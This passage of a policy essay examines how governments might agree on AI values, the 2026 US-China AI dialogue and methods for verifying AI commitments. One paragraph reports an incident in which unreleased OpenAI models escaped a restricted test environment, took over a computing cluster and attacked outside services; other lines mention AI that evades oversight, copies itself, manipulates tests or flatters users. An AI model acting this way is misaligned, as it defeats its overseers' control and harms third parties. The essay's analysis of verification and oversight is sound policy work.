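Groups could also gain by pooling some of what they received. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes goods that everyone values no matter who provides them. Suppose each of two groups values a unit of resources spent on its own private aims at 1, a unit spent on the other's private aims at 0, and a unit spent on preserving wilderness at 0.7. Acting alone, each group would spend everything on its private aims. If they agreed to spend one unit each on wilderness, each would get 1.4 instead of 1. This works only if the groups share some goals and each can trust the other to contribute.

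Many people care about what happens outside their own group's portion, as the reader who objected to equal weighting pointed out. A person who thinks torture is wrong wants it to end everywhere. Division would also be hard to reverse. Yudkowsky argues that people who begin with a joint decision can still choose to divide later, but that once they have divided, they have no process for changing the rules together. Children born in a group's portion would grow up under values they never agreed to.

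Developers are similarly trying to make a single model serve people with different values today. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the usual training methods fit a model to average preferences, which hides differences between people. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reviews work on "pluralistic alignment", which aims to represent conflicting values instead of removing the conflict.

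A shared AI model can set out the range of reasonable answers, adopt the values that a user chooses, or give each answer as often as a particular population would. An agreement between governments would have to specify which approach it required. A model that adopts its user's values, for example, will help a government silence its critics unless some other rule prevents this.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) focuses more on how a model argues. It recommends that the model keep disagreements visible instead of echoing the user, and change its position for good reasons but not to please anyone. This could be useful in negotiations, where a model that agreed with each side might lead both to believe they had won.

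A chatbot can give each user a different answer, but some decisions have a single outcome for everyone. For example, if the United States and China asked a shared AI whether to allow a larger training run, the run would either go ahead or not.

### Agreeing only on what to forbid

Governments with very different values might still agree that no AI should help with certain acts. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

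Bostrom and colleagues note a general consensus that international law forbids slavery, torture and genocide under rules that no state may set aside. Broader rights are harder to agree on. Almost every country has ratified the two main human rights covenants, but China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Rights that depend on either covenant might therefore be hard to include in a treaty that needs both governments' support.

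*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) recommends a longer list of requirements, arguing that some human values produce failed states and extreme inequality. Every AI would have to be competent, accurate about facts, honest and lawful, while cultures could differ on language, manners and a wide range of legitimate tradeoffs. The paper responds to the objection that this minimum itself comes from one culture. Lawfulness is probably the most awkward requirement for a treaty, because an AI that obeyed each country's laws would have to enforce censorship in one country and refuse to in another.

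Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also combines firm limits with room for judgment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's hope that people "across ethical traditions" would recognize Claude's ethics as sensible. Claude is also meant to preserve democratic institutions and oppose dangerous concentrations of power. Lawfare traces this approach to the liberal philosophy of John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with different worldviews could all accept, but questions how widely the approach could be accepted, since many traditions put family or collective harmony ahead of individual choice. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept such a text unchanged, although it might accept many of the individual prohibitions.

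A list of prohibitions would leave most of the dispute over benefits unresolved. An AI could obey bans on slavery, torture and genocide and still give 99% of the world's new wealth to the country that built it. Governments would also have to agree on what each ban covers. If some digital minds can suffer, for example, a ban on slavery might apply to the AI workers that an entire economy depends on.

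## US-China talks on superintelligence

Nearly every proposal needs the United States and China to agree. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

### The September agreement

China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is three sentences long and is the seventh of eight items. The two sides agree to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange in November 2026, and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

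The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it with the Chinese version, which differs in only a few words. In the American version, the next exchange is due "by" November, and the talks are called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

Despite the name "super intelligence dialogue", neither the US nor the Chinese version has a provision specific to systems far more capable than people. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, including chatbots. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI".

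The governments wrote "next exchange" probably because officials had already held one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported discussions of AI during trade consultations just before the summit. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel at those meetings. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

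An incident from July 2026 shows why the definition matters. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. It could have argued that this one didn't qualify because the victims weren't governments. A warning would also have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had unreleased models capable of such an attack. A government therefore has a reason not to report the incidents its rival would most want to hear about.

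Even when a channel exists, one side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The dialogue could help build that habit even if its early meetings produce little.

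### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor the Reuters report on its results mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have served as the November exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

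According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their whole relationship.

Bessent reported the most specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said the rule covered "major" operations, which is much narrower. Xiong's account doesn't mention a military agreement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to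 use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war, if China understands the agreement the same way.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety. The phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither the Chinese account nor the Reuters report, so it is weak evidence that the leaders settled on any particular rules.

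### What the two sides have not agreed

The September texts are short enough to check point by point.

| | September agreement | What the November accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on building AI | None | None |
| Verification | None | Plans to compare methods of testing models |
| Alignment target | None | Human control, especially over major military action |
| Benefits for other countries | None | None |

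On limits, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow AI development.

Comparing test methods would be useful, because the United States and China can't write a rule about passing a test until they agree on the test. It isn't verification, though, since each government could explain how it tests models without showing the other any results.

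Human control doesn't settle the alignment target either, because the principle concerns who gives the orders, not whose interests the AI should serve. A model would be under human control whether it obeyed every order from an American general or a Chinese one.

The word "benefits" appears in the September agreement only as a topic for discussion. Kenya gets no share of the benefits and has no seat at the talks. China is pursuing its offers to poorer countries through its own new organization, while the American government opposes wider governance on principle. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

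### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could verify AI commitments. The forum is a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, and the paper's twelve authors include Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. The paper argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks, but that they first have to turn a goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check.

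The military commitment shows how hard this can be. "A human must be involved" doesn't specify which human or what involvement means. A checkable version might require every order to fire a missile to carry a named officer's digital signature, given at least five minutes after the AI proposed the target. An inspector could compare the signatures and times. But an officer could meet this requirement by signing 200 orders without reading them, leaving the decisions to the AI. Each army would also have to show its command systems to a rival. Harack and colleagues expected AI weapons to stay hard to verify even after five years of work.

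Testing before release is easier to define. The claim could be that the model customers now use passed an agreed test before a certain date. Inspectors would have to establish that this is the model that was tested, that the test took place before that date, and that the score was high enough to pass.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For the testing claim, the work might divide like this:

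| Approach | What it could contribute | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Auditors watch the test, read the records and question staff | They may learn secrets, or miss what the company hides |
| Proof-based | A hash and cryptographic evidence tie the score to one exact model | It covers only the model the developer declared |
| Infrastructure-based | Equipment in the data center shows whether a different model is running | Both sides have to trust the equipment |

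An auditor could tell whether the test was sensible, which a hash can't show. But none of the three approaches would catch a company that used an untested model only inside its own laboratories, because the claim is about models that serve customers. To cover internal use, the negotiators would have to write a broader claim, and inspectors would then need to account for much more of the company's computing.

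Shih and colleagues caution that the methods differ in maturity. Practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and work with governments and companies.

### Building tools that both sides trust

The paper also draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could do together and the limits of such cooperation. Nuclear history has examples of both.

In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts worked together on arms control and on protecting nuclear material. In Beijing in 1998, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for such material. The program ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A joint AI program could end the same way after one serious spying case, even if its engineers had done nothing wrong.

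The United States and China have cooperated better on projects that don't involve either side's most valuable secrets. China had supplied Ghana and Nigeria with small research reactors that ran on weapons-grade uranium. The United States and China helped convert the reactors to safer fuel, and the old fuel went back to China in 2017 and 2018. This also made two countries without nuclear weapons safer, a greater benefit than the current AI dialogue offers anyone outside it.

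Shih and colleagues consider how to organize research on verification so that both countries trust the results. Neither country would trust a network recorder that the other had designed alone, so one option is to hold joint trials. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods before relying on such measurements in a treaty.

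American and Chinese engineers could build a recorder together and test it during the training of an open AI model. Because the developer would already plan to publish the weights, a flaw in the recorder would do little harm. Each side could then try to cheat the recorder and report what worked, though each might hold back its best attacks to use later. The trial would reveal many design mistakes, but success wouldn't show that the recorder could handle a cluster of 100,000 chips whose owner was determined to cheat.

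The dispute over chips complicates verification. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, inspectors will need access to Chinese chip factories as well as to TSMC's customer records.

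### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, thinks a pact could work even if the two governments never trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) reasons that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. She doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or the values AI should serve, but neither would gain from losing control of systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or help people make biological weapons.

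Wagman would therefore have them negotiate when to slow AI development, without setting a permanent limit on its pace. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating tests, or a sudden jump in computing power. If these signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached it.

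She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and penalized heavily enough that complying is the better choice. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection. Inspectors needed a 40% chance of catching Northland when it stood to lose 15, but if the penalty rises to 40, a 20% chance is enough. It is hard to find a penalty that large to impose on the United States or China.

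Most of Wagman's warning signs are also hard to see from outside. Satellites might show new data centers, but only a company knows how much of its research its models do. Her plan needs kinds of inspection that the two governments haven't begun to discuss in public. It also deliberately doesn't set an alignment target, which probably makes it easier to negotiate but leaves other countries without any assurance about what the AI will be for.

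### Will the leaders slow down?

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) appeared ten days before the September summit. Its full title also includes a caution against counting the two leaders out.

Officials' statements since then support the pessimistic half. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent called America's lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Xi has spoken more favorably about safety, but he did not offer to limit Chinese development in the statements from either summit.

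The Center for American Progress' *Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard* (2026) argues instead that the administration gave up long-term leverage for temporary truces and won nothing meaningful on AI. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the September text does contain very little.

The reason for hope is that Trump and Xi keep meeting, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their personal relationship is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last decades, since Trump's term ends in January 2029.

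### Verification research first

IFP would start by developing the tools. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP is unsure how dangerous such research will be, or how much it will speed up progress. It favors preparing anyway, because little is lost by preparing well if the danger proves small, and because frightened politicians without better options might adopt crude ones, such as banning new data centers.

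The report recommends that the government's AI testing center and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, shared test hardware and one fully verifiable data center. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. The US-China dialogue would then draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to check compliance.

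Like Wagman, IFP wants thresholds set in advance. Once automated research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. This is milder than a halt, and IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

Other parts of the plan may make cooperation harder. IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. Chinese officials could conclude that the United States wants to inspect China's computing while cutting off its chip supply. IFP would presumably reply that China has more reason to negotiate when it is behind, though Baruch's experience in 1946 suggests that a country that is behind may hurry to catch up instead.

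Timing is the other difficulty. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. Harack and colleagues thought it would take up to five years of serious effort to become able to verify rules for data centers, so an effort begun now might not finish until late 2031. A deal made before then would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as satellite images, informants and inspections to confirm that chips are switched off.
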